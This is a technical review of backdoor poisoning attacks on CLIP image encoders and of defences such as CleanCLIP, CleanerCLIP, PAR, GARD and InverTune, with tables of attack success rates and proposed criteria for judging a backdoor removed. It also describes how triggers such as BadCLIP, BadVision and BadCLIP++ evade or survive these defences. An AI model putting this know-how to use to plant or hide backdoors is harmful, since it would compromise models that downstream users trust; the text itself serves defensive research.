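When Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model on poisoned data with the combined loss, they stopped only the clean-label attack. The pair loss still trained the model on the poisoned pairs at every pass, which kept reinforcing the link that the unimodal loss had to weaken.

Verma and colleagues found that such a model is also harder to repair. This matters because several successors of CLIP, such as SLIP, add a unimodal loss in pretraining to gain accuracy. The researchers trained models on 3 million and 6 million pairs, either with CLIP's loss alone or with both losses, and poisoned 0.05% of the data. They chose models with similar clean accuracy to compare, and all of those trained from scratch with the patch had an ASR above 99%. They then applied CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs for 20 passes, at eight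 or more learning rates, and measured each model after every pass.

They counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or lower. Among all the clean models from all the runs, they picked the most accurate one and compared it with the model before the repair. The table gives the change in clean accuracy as a share of the original accuracy, so −45% means that accuracy fell from 23.86% to 13.05%:

| Poisoned model | Pretrained with the pair loss | Pretrained with both losses |
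|---|---|---|
| Patch, ResNet-50, 3 million pairs | +3% | −17% |
| Patch, ResNet-50, 6 million pairs | +1% | −45% |
| Patch with correct captions, ResNet-50 | +10% | −16% |
| Patch, vision transformer, 6 million pairs | −30% | −41% |
| Patch, published CLIP fine-tuned on 6 million pairs | −17% | −33% |

The second column is worse in every row. The first column also limits what one can claim for CleanCLIP, since the repair avoided a loss of accuracy only for a ResNet-50 that had learned the backdoor from scratch. For the published CLIP, the most realistic case, reducing the ASR below 5% lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. Bansal and colleagues lost much less accuracy on the same model, but they stopped at an ASR of 17%.

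The third row is hard to reconcile with Bansal and colleagues' success against the clean-label attack. If pretraining with both losses had blocked the attack here too, the model would have counted as clean from the start and needed no repair, so the backdoor must have taken hold in this run. Because the two teams used similar triggers, the protection against clean-label poisoning may depend on training details that neither has identified.

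Verma and colleagues conclude that the columns differ because training with both losses implants the backdoor more strongly. Another possible explanation is that the unimodal loss has no effect on a model that has already trained with it. They tested this by adding a third loss, deep clustering, which had not been used to train the model before. It sorts the images into 1,000 groups and trains the encoder to predict each image's group. In one version, a much stronger model did the sorting, to test how well the approach could possibly work. Neither version removed the backdoor without harming the model.

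Only one unfamiliar loss was tested, and another might have worked. "More strongly" also needs explaining, because the models in both columns started with nearly the same ASR. One possible explanation builds on the idea that altered copies partly activate the trigger's weights. An encoder pretrained with both losses has to link the patch to the target while keeping its embeddings stable under alterations. This favours trigger features that random alterations don't activate, so ε is close to zero. When CleanCLIP later penalises movement under the same alterations, b hardly changes. No experiment has tested this explanation.

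Experiments gave less support to the idea of a general disturbance. Verma and colleagues shrank all the weights and added random noise to them, at 75 different settings. They chose the most accurate model whose ASR was below 15% and fine-tuned it with CleanCLIP. If clean data restored only the ordinary links, this should have produced an accurate model without the backdoor, but none of the runs did. Strong regularisation, which keeps the weights small, also failed at every setting they tried. Using twice as much clean data, five times as many passes or a higher weight on the unimodal loss improved the trade-off slightly but also failed.

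The researchers advise developers who train on web data to use CLIP's loss alone, so that they can repair the model later. They accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat. But in Bansal and colleagues' experiments with poisoned data, adding the unimodal loss didn't clearly improve accuracy, though those models were small. The advice doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, since its developer has already chosen the loss.

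### Imperfect data and the problem of when to stop

CleanCLIP assumes that the fine-tuning data contains no poisoned pairs, and even a few make it much less effective. Verma and colleagues included five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 used for fine-tuning, a tenth of the poisoning rate in the pretraining data. For models pretrained with the pair loss, CleanCLIP could then lower the attack success rate (ASR) only to roughly 30% to 50% without losing accuracy. Models pretrained with both losses did worse. The one pretrained on 6 million pairs lost about 80% of its accuracy before its ASR reached 5%, and the ASR of the one pretrained on 3 million never fell below 90%.

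In the toy encoder, t is 1 on a poisoned image, so b has a gradient through which the pair loss preserves the link to the target. Training for 20 passes on a clean set with five poisoned pairs gives the encoder 100 exposures to poisoned data. The weakest backdoor that Bansal and colleagues planted took 4,800 such exposures to create. Maintaining a backdoor evidently takes far less poisoned data than creating one, so the clean set needs much stricter checking than the original data. At 100,000 pairs, the clean set is small enough for a person or a filter to check every pair.

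The results in the table above also depend on knowing the trigger, which a real user wouldn't know. The researchers used it to measure the ASR and pick the best model from every run. For models pretrained with the pair loss, not knowing the trigger hardly matters. In the three runs that the paper traces in detail, accuracy stayed high and the ASR fell smoothly, so a user could train for as long as possible and keep the last version. For models pretrained with both losses, the best version appeared partway through the run, and further training could lower the accuracy and raise the ASR again. Without the trigger, a user would see only the accuracy, which doesn't show when the backdoor is weakest.

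### Changing the captions, and triggers built to survive

CleanerCLIP, Xun and colleagues' extension of CleanCLIP, tries to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen word by training on true and false versions of a small sample of captions. Because the defender doesn't know which word the attacker chose, the method replaces either the adjectives, the verb or the nouns, selected at random. The replacements come from lists of 3,000 words compiled with ChatGPT and the lexical database WordNet.

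With P_i and N_i as the embeddings of the true and the false version of caption i, one half of the added loss has a form close to this:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_i,P_i\rangle/t_p)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\langle I_i,P_j\rangle/t_p)+\sum_{k}\exp(\langle I_i,N_k\rangle/t_n)}$$

Here K is the number of captions in the sample, and t_p and t_n are separate temperatures for true and false captions. The other half of the loss swaps image and text. Without the last sum in the denominator, this would be CLIP's usual loss on shortened captions. The false captions make the task harder, because a caption that differs from the true one in a single word is difficult to reject by general topic alone. The model has to attend to individual words, which shifts the text embeddings.

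In the toy encoder, fine-tuning on clean data leaves b unchanged but can turn the banana caption's embedding away from it, so someone who used only the image encoder would get little of the benefit.

CleanerCLIP had its biggest advantage against BadCLIP, a 2024 attack that leaves no separate cluster of triggered images for the unimodal loss to break up. In the models that Xun and colleagues tested, BadCLIP's ASR was 52 percentage points lower after CleanerCLIP than after CleanCLIP. The difference was 64 points on a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful if the target is among the model's ten most likely labels.

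These models acquired their backdoors when the published CLIP was fine-tuned, so the figures may not apply to a model that learned the trigger during pretraining. BadCLIP++, a 2026 successor, also optimises its trigger to persist through fine-tuning, and that trigger survives better than ordinary ones do. CleanerCLIP is two years older, so its evaluation could not have included this attack.

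## Measuring what remains after a defence

When a defence brings the ASR close to zero, the trigger rarely produces the target in the researchers' test, but the encoder may still react to the trigger in ways that this test doesn't show. It helps to check separately whether the known trigger still makes the model choose the target, whether it still moves the embedding, and whether the learned rule can come back or cause errors in another task, because the answers can differ for the same model.

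### Limits of the attack success rate

For CLIP, researchers usually measure the attack success rate with zero-shot classification on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, leaving out images from the target class. Each image counts as either a success or a failure, which discards a lot of information.

Suppose a picture of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with the dog caption and 0.15 with the banana caption, and the trigger raises the banana similarity to 0.29. The model still labels the picture "dog", so the attack has failed, although the similarity to the target has nearly doubled. If an application had no dog category and the next-best caption had a similarity of 0.20, the model would label the same picture "banana".

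The ASR of a harmless model isn't zero either. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) compares several attacks on encoders trained only on CIFAR-10 images. With ten classes, a random guess hits the target 10% of the time, and one of the attacks never exceeded that level. Another had an ASR of about 13% with MoCo v2, which is only about three points above chance but could be mistaken for a weak backdoor.

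On ImageNet the chance level is far lower, but it varies because a model picks some classes more often than others. A model that Wang and colleagues backdoored with "mushroom" as the target gave that label to 0.296% of clean images, including the real mushrooms. After GARD, their repair method, the ASR was 0.63%, about twice that rate. The difference might be a remnant of the backdoor, or the triggered images might be harder to classify. Running the same images through a clean model would help tell which.

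Because the ASR ignores wrong answers other than the target, researchers should report accuracy on triggered images as well.

### Putting the published distances on one scale

Trigger displacement compares the embedding of an image with that of the same image plus the trigger. Bansal and colleagues define it as

$$D=2-2\cos\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{trig}})\big)$$

where f is the image encoder, x the clean image and x_trig the triggered one. CLIP's embeddings have length 1, so D is the squared distance between the two points. It is 0 if the trigger changes nothing and 2 if it turns the embedding by a right angle. Wang and colleagues report the plain distance d and the cosine, so one has to square d, or convert the cosine, before comparing their figures with those for CleanCLIP.

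Bansal and colleagues measured D on 500 ImageNet images with their faint-noise trigger, called Blended. Wang and colleagues measured two attacks with optimised triggers. BadCLIP uses a small patch, and BadVision spreads a barely visible change over the whole image. The table converts all the values:

| Trigger | Model | Mean cosine | D | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | Never poisoned | 0.80 | 0.40 | not reported |
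| Faint noise | Poisoned | 0.19 | 1.62 | 99.45% |
| Faint noise | After CleanCLIP | 0.72 | 0.57 | 9.8% |
| Faint noise | After fine-tuning with labels | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0% |
| BadCLIP | Poisoned | 0.309 | 1.38 | 99.94% |
| BadCLIP | After GARD | 0.993 | 0.014 | 0.82% |
| BadVision | Poisoned | 0.548 | 0.90 | 99.56% |
| BadVision | After GARD | 0.817 | 0.37 | 0.63% |

Displacement and ASR rank the repaired models differently. After fine-tuning with labels, the attack never succeeded, but the trigger moved the embedding further than it did after CleanCLIP, where nearly one attack in ten succeeded. After GARD, the ASR was below 1% for both optimised triggers and slightly lower for BadVision than for BadCLIP, but D was about 26 times as large for BadVision.

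The two halves of the table come from different encoders, so small differences between the halves mean little. Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 3 million pairs, while Wang and colleagues started from the published CLIP with a vision transformer. Encoders can also differ in how far apart they place unrelated pictures. A displacement of 0.37 is large if two random pictures are typically 0.5 apart and modest if they are 1.5 apart, so it would be useful to report that typical distance alongside D.

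An average can also hide images that still move a long way. Because Wang and colleagues give both the mean distance and the mean cosine, one can work out how much the distance varies from image to image:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=\big(2-2\,\overline{\cos}\big)-\bar d^{\,2}$$

The bars denote means over the test images. For BadVision after GARD, the mean distance is 0.588 and the variance is 0.366 − 0.346 = 0.020, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.14. Before GARD, the mean was 0.946 and the standard deviation about 0.10. GARD therefore reduced the distance on average, but not equally for all images. If the distances roughly follow a bell curve, about one image in six still moves by more than 0.73, which corresponds to a D of 0.53.

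### Distance and direction

Displacement (D) measures how far the trigger moves an image, whereas the ASR depends on where the image ends up. In a space with three dimensions, one each for dogs, bananas and cars, a clean photograph of a dog might lie at (1, 0, 0). Suppose the trigger moves it to (0.8, 0.6, 0) in one encoder and to (0.8, 0, 0.6) in another. D is 0.40 in both cases, and both encoders still label the photograph "dog", but only the first has moved it well towards "banana". If "banana" is the attacker's target, the first encoder has a residual backdoor that neither D nor the ASR distinguishes from the harmless movement in the second.

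A directional measure separates the two. With g(t) as the embedding of the target caption, the shift towards the target is

$$s=\cos\big(f(x_{\text{trig}}),g(t)\big)-\cos\big(f(x),g(t)\big)$$

The shift is 0.6 for the first encoder and 0 for the second. Measuring it needs no extra data, since computing the zero-shot ASR already requires both similarities. One should also compute the shift towards a sample of other captions, because a trigger that makes an image slightly more similar to every caption isn't evidence of a particular target.

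A small displacement does limit what the trigger can do. Let u and v be the embeddings of the clean and the triggered image, and b and c those of the banana and dog captions. The trigger can change the difference between the two similarities by at most

$$|(v-u)\cdot(b-c)|\le\|v-u\|\,\|b-c\|$$

Suppose the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so they are 0.63 apart. At the mean distance for BadCLIP after GARD, 0.107, the difference between an image's scores for the two captions can change by at most 0.07. A dog picture that scores 0.30 for "dog" and 0.15 for "banana" would therefore keep its label. At the mean distance for BadVision, 0.588, the limit is 0.37, and the label could easily change if the embedding moved in the right direction. The low ASR shows that the label mostly doesn't change for this trigger and these captions. A small displacement gives stronger assurance because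 it can rule out a label change whichever direction the embedding moves.

Even zero displacement can be misleading. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a D of zero for any trigger but would be useless, so clean accuracy has to accompany D.

### Comparing with a clean model that had the same treatment

Adding a patch or noise changes a picture, so even a normal encoder will move its embedding somewhat. In Bansal and colleagues' never-poisoned model, the faint noise produced a D of 0.40. Displacement is therefore evidence of a backdoor only when it exceeds what a comparable clean model shows.

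Subtracting 0.40 from the other figures leaves an excess of 1.22 for the poisoned model, 0.17 after CleanCLIP (14% of the poisoned model's excess) and 0.31 after fine-tuning with labels (25%). However, the model with a D of 0.40 had undergone neither treatment, and each treatment can change how an encoder reacts to altered pictures in general.

CleanCLIP trains an encoder to keep altered copies near the originals, so it would probably lower D in a clean model too. If it lowered D to 0.30, the true excess after CleanCLIP would be 0.27, not 0.17. Fine-tuning with labels could raise D instead, because it pushes classes apart and so might enlarge any movement between them. If it raised D in a clean model from 0.40 to 0.71, the labelled version would have no excess and the ranking would reverse. The published figures are compatible with either case.

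The comparison that would settle it needs a second model, trained on the same data without the poisoned pairs and then put through the same defence:

$$E=D_{\text{poisoned, defended}}-D_{\text{clean, defended}}$$

A value of E clearly above zero would mean that the encoder still responds to the trigger because of the poisoning. How far above zero E must be depends on how much it varies when researchers repeat the training with different random starting points. Measuring more images doesn't remove that variation.

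In an appendix, Wang and colleagues partly measure what remains by comparing six attacks with a clean reference model. GARD reduced displacement for all six. The recovery was especially strong for BadCLIP and for two attacks with plain patches. For a blended trigger and for SIG, a periodic pattern over the whole image, displacement fell substantially but did not return to the clean model's level. Yet the blended trigger had the lowest ASR of the six, at 0.01%. Wang and colleagues call the correction for BadVision "similar", so it is unclear how close it came to the clean level.

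The reference model is a clean encoder without GARD, whereas GARD trains an encoder to move less under disturbance. A clean encoder trained with GARD would probably have a lower D than the reference, so the comparison favours the defence. The shortfall for the blended trigger and SIG is therefore fairly good evidence that something remained. It isn't conclusive, because the backdoored models had extra training to plant the backdoor, which may have made them more sensitive to noise in general.

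### Whether the backdoor can come back

A weakened rule may still be present in the weights even when it no longer determines the model's answer. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that a low attack success rate (ASR) did not guarantee that a backdoor had been removed from an image classifier. They did not test CLIP. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) found the same for classifiers and for CLIP, including models repaired with CleanCLIP.

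CleanCLIP lowered both CLIP's ASR and the displacement described above, but didn't rule out the backdoor's return. Recovery tests, like displacement measurements, need a clean control. Zhu and colleagues found that clean classifiers also failed their test, though less often than defended ones, so a failure isn't always due to an old backdoor. They made this comparison only for classifiers, so the evidence for CLIP is somewhat weaker.

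Zhu and colleagues also propose a way to measure the remnant inside the network, the backdoor existence coefficient. It takes the neurons most affected by the trigger in the backdoored model and compares their activity on triggered images across three models. If S is the similarity of that activity in one layer, on a scale where identical activity scores 1, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\text{mean over layers of}\;\frac{S(\text{defended, backdoored})-S(\text{clean, backdoored})}{1-S(\text{clean, backdoored})}$$

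A coefficient of 0 means the defended model resembles the backdoored one no more than the clean model does, and a coefficient of 1 means the activity is unchanged. If a layer's similarity to the backdoored model is 0.7 for the defended model and 0.4 for the clean one, that layer contributes (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5. For image classifiers, the coefficient often stayed high after defences had brought the ASR nearly to zero.

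A defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights and usually keeps much of its structure, so it may resemble that model more than a separately trained clean one does, for reasons unrelated to the trigger. However, Zhu and colleagues found that for most attacks the coefficient correlated strongly with how recoverable the backdoor was, which this possible confound alone would not obviously explain. Using a clean model that had gone through the same defence as the comparison wouldn't remove the confound. That would require a version of the backdoored model whose backdoor had definitely been removed, and producing one is the problem the coefficient is supposed to help solve.

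Removing a substitute backdoor does not show that the original is gone. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the defender taught a text-retrieval encoder a substitute association and then removed it. The substitute's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on a set of 512 training pairs, but the original backdoor persisted. The defender could have taken the 0% as proof that the model was clean. The numbers don't carry over to CLIP, since this was a text encoder, but the same mistake is possible wherever the real trigger is unknown.

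### Other tasks built on the encoder

People use CLIP's embeddings for many things besides ImageNet classification, and a backdoor can be weak in one use and strong in another. Wang and colleagues tested repaired models on image-text retrieval as well, where the model has to find the caption that belongs to a picture. These are the ASRs for the vision transformer:

| Trigger | Defence | Classification | Retrieval |
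|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | None | 99.92% | 53.38% |
| Plain patch | Pair loss only | 44.09% | 1.76% |
| Plain patch | CleanCLIP | 31.46% | 1.32% |
| SIG | Perturb and Recover | 43.16% | 6.94% |
| BadCLIP | CleanCLIP | 77.48% | 99.32% |
| BadCLIP | Perturb and Recover | 19.59% | 99.34% |
| BadVision | CleanCLIP | 18.35% | 35.16% |

Against BadCLIP, the Perturb and Recover method stopped four attacks in five in classification but almost none in retrieval, so testing only classification would overstate its protection. The plain patch shows the reverse pattern, so neither task is consistently the stricter test. This is probably because classification compares an image with short, uniform captions such as "a photo of a mushroom", while retrieval uses natural sentences. A defence can move the triggered image away from one kind of text and leave it close to the other. The percentages for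 the two tasks also depend on the number of candidates and the definition of success, so the size of the gap matters less than the change in how the defences rank.

Classifiers trained on top of an encoder can also inherit its backdoor. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) tested backdoored image encoders with classifiers for other datasets, such as traffic signs and house numbers. Without a defence, the ASR of the encoder's trigger was often above 70% and in one case about 98%. If the new task doesn't include the target class, a test that counts only predictions of that class would find nothing, even if the trigger caused other errors.

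An encoder with a low attack success rate (ASR) at release may not keep it in later use. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the ASR of some image encoders rose sharply after fine-tuning for a new task, in one case from an average of about 7% to 54%. Testing only the released encoder would have missed most of that effect.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, often contain a CLIP encoder. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes LLaVA-1.5 as a CLIP image encoder and a language model connected by a small network called a projector. In that study, fine-tuning changes only the projector, so the encoder's response to a trigger still reaches the projector unchanged.

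*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025), which introduced BadVision, shows how severe the result can be. In one experiment, the attack had no target and simply aimed to make the model fail. The table gives LLaVA's scores for captions (on a scale that rewards overlap with human captions) and its accuracy in answering questions:

| Benchmark | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder, no trigger | Backdoored encoder, trigger |
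|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 95.6 | 2.4 |
| Flickr captions | 71.8 | 74.5 | 1.3 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 62.4 | 0.3 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 77.6 | 0.5 |

With a backdoored encoder, LLaVA did about as well as with a clean one when the trigger was absent, but it could barely use the image when the trigger was present. The attack success rate (ASR) can't measure this attack, because it counts outputs that match a target and this attack has none. The encoder's backdoor was intact, so the experiment doesn't show how much of a weakened backdoor's effect would carry over to LLaVA.

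LLaVA also receives more from the encoder than the single embedding that CLIP compares with captions. It uses 576 vectors, or visual tokens, that describe different parts of the picture. The displacements for CleanCLIP and GARD are for the single embedding. A repair could move that embedding back into place while the trigger still changes some of the tokens. Measuring D for each token would be a simple way to check this.

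Using a backdoored encoder to help train another model doesn't always pass the backdoor on. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) used CLIP only to help clean up a different model's training, and reports that a backdoored CLIP still removed that model's backdoor without transferring its own. This held even when both backdoors had the same trigger and target, though clean accuracy fell slightly. The study tested only a simple fixed patch, which the method could also detect through the other model. The final model didn't contain CLIP's encoder, which probably matters more to this result than the type of trigger.

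### What would justify calling a backdoor removed

All of the measurements below except clean accuracy require knowing the trigger, so they can validate a defence on backdoors that researchers planted themselves, but they can't show that a model downloaded from an unknown source is free of backdoors. The measurements that require the trigger also need at least one control, a model trained on the same data without the poisoned pairs and then put through the same defence. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference from the control they will tolerate, and repeat the training several times, since a single run could meet the threshold by chance.

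1. On clean images, the defended model should keep its accuracy. Otherwise the defence may have removed the backdoor by damaging the encoder.
2. On triggered images, both the ASR and the ordinary accuracy should match the control. Matching the ASR alone would allow the trigger to cause other errors.
3. The displacement D and the shift towards the target should match the control, for the most affected images as well as on average. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report a clean model that had gone through their defence, so their distances don't yet meet this condition.
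4. A recovery test with the original trigger should succeed no more often than on the control. CleanCLIP probably fails here, given what Zhu and colleagues found, and Wang and colleagues' tests of GARD don't include one.
5. The second condition should also hold in each task for which people will use the encoder, after any fine-tuning that the task involves. For a vision-language model, this includes the answers it gives and the visual tokens it receives.

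A defence that meets only the first two conditions has suppressed the attack in one task. That may be enough for someone who uses the model only for that task and never trains it further, but it doesn't justify publishing the encoder as clean.

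## Repairing the representation directly

Clean image-caption pairs provide little training signal to change an encoder's response to a trigger that none of them contains. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still search for changes to an image that move its embedding much too far, and then train the encoder to ignore those changes. Wang and colleagues' method, GARD, does this. Other methods reconstruct a likely trigger first, or move the whole model away from its poisoned state.

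### Why an untargeted search can find a backdoor

The toy encoder z = As + tb, where s is the content of the image and t the presence of the trigger, shows why this might work. Suppose A leaves the content unchanged, b is (0, 3), and a search can change s and t together by a total length of r. Changing only the content moves the embedding by r, while changing only t moves it by 3r. A search for the largest movement therefore mostly changes t, even when it is given no information about the trigger or the target.

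The resulting images partly activate the trigger's weights, so training on them changes b. The speed at which b shrinks is proportional to the square of the activation strength. If random alterations activate those weights at a tenth of full strength and a search reaches half, b shrinks 25 times as fast with the search.

All of this assumes that the search can find the trigger. A search confined to a small patch can't find a trigger that covers the whole image. A real encoder may also respond only when most of the trigger is present, in which case small changes don't help guide the search. Clean encoders also have sensitive directions, so a large movement doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

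### PAR: moving the model instead of the image

PAR, the method introduced in *Perturb and Recover*, fits this idea only loosely, because it doesn't search for changes to the input. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model and trains the working copy to place clean images somewhere else. With f as the image encoder under repair and f₀ as the frozen one, the average squared distance over a batch of N images is

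$$S_f=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|f(x_n)-f_0(x_n)\|^2$$

PAR computes the same quantity, S_g, for the captions. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}-\tfrac12\big([S_f\le\tau]\,S_f+[S_g\le\tau]\,S_g\big)$$

where each square bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if it doesn't. (The threshold τ has nothing to do with CLIP's temperature.) The subtracted terms reward distance from the poisoned model until it exceeds τ. After that, only CLIP's loss on clean pairs remains, and it restores the match between images and captions.

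The researchers set τ to 2.15, a squared distance that corresponds to a cosine similarity of about −0.08, so PAR turns the average clean embedding by slightly more than a right angle. This change is drastic, but the loss doesn't require it to remove the backdoor. If training reversed the sign of every image and caption embedding, S_f and S_g would reach their maximum of 4, but every similarity between an image and a caption would stay the same, so a dog with the trigger would still match the banana caption.

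PAR therefore works only if it removes the trigger's rule from the weights. The researchers argue that a large enough perturbation destroys the false link and that training on clean pairs then restores only the ordinary links. This resembles the "general disturbance" explanation of CleanCLIP, which Verma and colleagues' experiments with random noise did not support. PAR may do better than random noise because it moves the weights in a chosen direction while restoring accuracy.

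These are the ASRs on ImageNet after fine-tuning on 250,000 clean pairs:

| Trigger | ResNet-50, CleanCLIP | ResNet-50, PAR | ViT-B/32, CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of random noise | 14.5% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 0.1% |
| Striped patch | 62.3% | 42.4% | 86.8% | 50.1% |
| Noise over the whole image | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes over the whole image | 61.8% | 0.1% | 15.2% | 0.1% |
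| Faint triangles | 48.7% | 10.3% | 91.4% | 15.9% |
| Overlaid text | 42.4% | 18.1% | 62.9% | 37.3% |
| BadCLIP | 40.1% | 30.4% | 19.6% | 18.2% |

PAR did better than CleanCLIP in every row, with similar clean accuracy. Raising the weight of CleanCLIP's unimodal loss hardly changed the ASR of the striped patch on ResNet-50, even at weights that damaged accuracy. This supports the view that random alterations don't resemble such a trigger.

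The title of the paper's method section describes a defence "without bias to specific triggers", which is too strong. PAR nearly eliminated the attacks that used whole-image noise or stripes, but the striped patch kept an ASR of 42% to 50%, even though the researchers had tuned τ on that trigger with ResNet-50. They chose the value that gave PAR about the same clean accuracy as CleanCLIP. A higher value would have lowered the ASR further but also reduced accuracy somewhat. On ViT-B/32, the faint triangles had an ASR after PAR of 15.9% in classification but 91.5% in COCO caption retrieval.

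PAR also worked with synthetic clean data, using images from a text-to-image model. With 250,000 synthetic pairs, the ASR of the striped patch on ViT-B/32 was 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for the same number of real pairs. Clean accuracy was 50.0% instead of 54.4%. With 500,000 synthetic pairs, ASR was 3.7% and clean accuracy was 48.0%. Some of the drop in ASR may come from a larger disturbance of the model, since accuracy fell as well. Still, synthetic data would help a user who can't find enough trustworthy pairs.

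### InverTune: guessing the target, then rebuilding a trigger

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InverTune*, try to recover the backdoor before removing it. They begin with a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern r that misleads the model on as many images as possible. Write c_k for the embedding of the caption for class k, and y for the true class of image x. The search maximises

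$$\text{mean over }x\text{ of}\;\Big[\max_{k\neq y}\cos\big(f(x+r),c_k\big)-\cos\big(f(x+r),c_y\big)\Big]$$

The search may push an image towards any wrong class. In a backdoored model, the easiest wrong class should be the attacker's target, because the encoder already has a direction that leads there from any image. InverTune therefore picks the class whose share of the predictions rises most when the pattern is present:

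$$\hat y=\arg\max_{k}\big(P_{\text{adv}}(k)-P_{\text{clean}}(k)\big)$$

In Sun and colleagues' example, the target was "mushroom". Its share rose by 97 percentage points. The second-largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

InverTune next reconstructs a trigger for the suspected class. It learns a pattern p and a mask m, which determines how much of the pattern shows at each pixel:

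$$\tilde x=m\odot p+(1-m)\odot x$$

Here ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The learned trigger must bring images close to the suspected caption. Three further penalties discourage unnecessary movement of the embedding, changes to the picture, and a large mask. The reconstructed triggers often looked little like the real ones, but they activated the backdoors in 76% to 91% of cases.

Finally, InverTune compares the network's internal activity with and without the reconstructed trigger. It selects the layers that differ most, finds the cluster of neurons in them that reacts most strongly, and changes only those neurons. The loss is

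$$\sum_{i}\|a_i(x)-a_i(\tilde x)\|^2+\beta\,\big(\cos(f(x),c_y)-\cos(f_0(x),c_y)\big)^2$$

where a_i is the activity of selected neuron i and f₀ is the encoder before repair. The first term makes these neurons ignore the trigger, and the second preserves the model's similarities on clean images. When Sun and colleagues set β to zero, the ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about what a random guess would achieve. At their chosen value of 0.5, BadCLIP's ASR on ResNet-50 dropped from 98.36% to 0.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.32% to 55.25%. This last stage takes 200 steps on a single batch of 64 images, though the earlier stages draw on 50,000.

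### What happens when the guess is wrong

Everything after the first stage depends on the suspected class. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving InverTune other classes for the same backdoor, whose true target was "mushroom":

| Class given to InverTune | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.49% | 55.25% |
| Agaric | 0.97% | 55.70% |
| Maillot | 49.38% | 55.99% |
| Cardigan | 57.56% | 56.19% |
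| Bee | 78.88% | 56.48% |

The repair worked almost as well with a near-synonym as with the true target, but with an unrelated class it left most of the backdoor in place. Clean accuracy was slightly higher when the repair failed, so a user who didn't know the trigger would see no sign of the failure.

Wang and colleagues found that InverTune identified "maraca" as the target of their BadVision model instead of the true target, "mushroom", which ranked seventh by share of predictions. They report that InverTune uses a local patch in its search, whereas BadVision's trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. After repair, the attack success rate was 55.70%.

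BadVision differs from other attacks in more than the shape of its trigger, so they also ran a controlled test. They took a BadCLIP model with the target "banana" and replaced its optimised patch with an optimised pattern over the whole image, leaving everything else the same. With the patch, InverTune identified "banana" correctly. With the whole-image pattern, it chose "screen" and left an ASR of 72.62%. Giving it the correct target reduced the ASR to 3.45%, with identical clean accuracy in both cases. This shows that the later stages could handle a whole-image trigger and that the failure came from identifying the wrong target.

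InverTune does work against some whole-image triggers. Sun and colleagues reduced the ASR to below 0.3% for blended noise, a periodic pattern and warping. Wang and colleagues found ASRs of 2% for a blended trigger and 10% for a periodic one on ViT-B/32. Perhaps these cruder triggers make the encoder sensitive in ways that a patch can also exploit, while an optimised pattern doesn't. An obvious remedy would be to search with a whole-image perturbation as well as a patch.

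The TBAR method in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) similarly depends on the trigger. When the researchers knew the trigger, TBAR removed 99% of the backdoor and kept 96% of clean accuracy on average. For unknown attacks, they combined it with reverse-engineered triggers and also reported good results, but the defense again depends on the reconstruction being close enough.

### Which parts of the encoder carry the trigger

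The distinction between local and whole-image triggers also appears inside the network. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and processes them in layers. In each layer, attention heads pass information between squares, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each square separately. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, break an image's embedding down into the contributions of these parts. With a for the contribution of head h in layer l and m for that of the layer's MLP, the sum is roughly

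$$z\approx\sum_{l}\sum_{h}a_{l,h}+\sum_{l}m_{l}$$

This shows which terms change when the trigger is present. Patches mainly affected attention heads, almost all in the last layer, while whole-image patterns mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. One plausible reason is that attention has to carry a patch's information from one corner to the rest of the representation, whereas a whole-image pattern is already in every square of the image.

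Some heads in the last layer were unaffected and kept their ordinary roles, such as representing colour or location, so a defender could repair the affected heads and leave the others alone. While the model is in use, He and colleagues detect affected heads and correct their contributions, or reject an image if too many heads look affected for that image.

Like contrastive prompting, this method leaves the backdoor in the encoder's weights. It is probably weaker against whole-image patterns, because it looks for affected attention heads and those patterns act mostly through MLPs.

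Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that CLIP encodes many features beyond those that help predict a dataset's classes, so a trigger can easily change the embedding. Their defence tunes visual prompts, small learned inputs that accompany the image, to make the features more resistant to triggers. If they are right, some of the sensitivity that repair methods remove existed before any poisoning.

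### Constraining attention during training

*Semantic Shield* acts on attention earlier, while the model learns from poisoned data. It matches regions of the image with the concepts that a language model lists for the caption. It also penalises attention to regions that match none of these concepts, so a patch of noise should have little influence on the embedding.

The method also gives each pair a weight λ in CLIP's loss. With r_p as the embedding of region p and e_q as that of concept q, the weight depends on the best total match:

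$$\lambda_i=\max_{q}\sum_{p}r_p\cdot e_q$$

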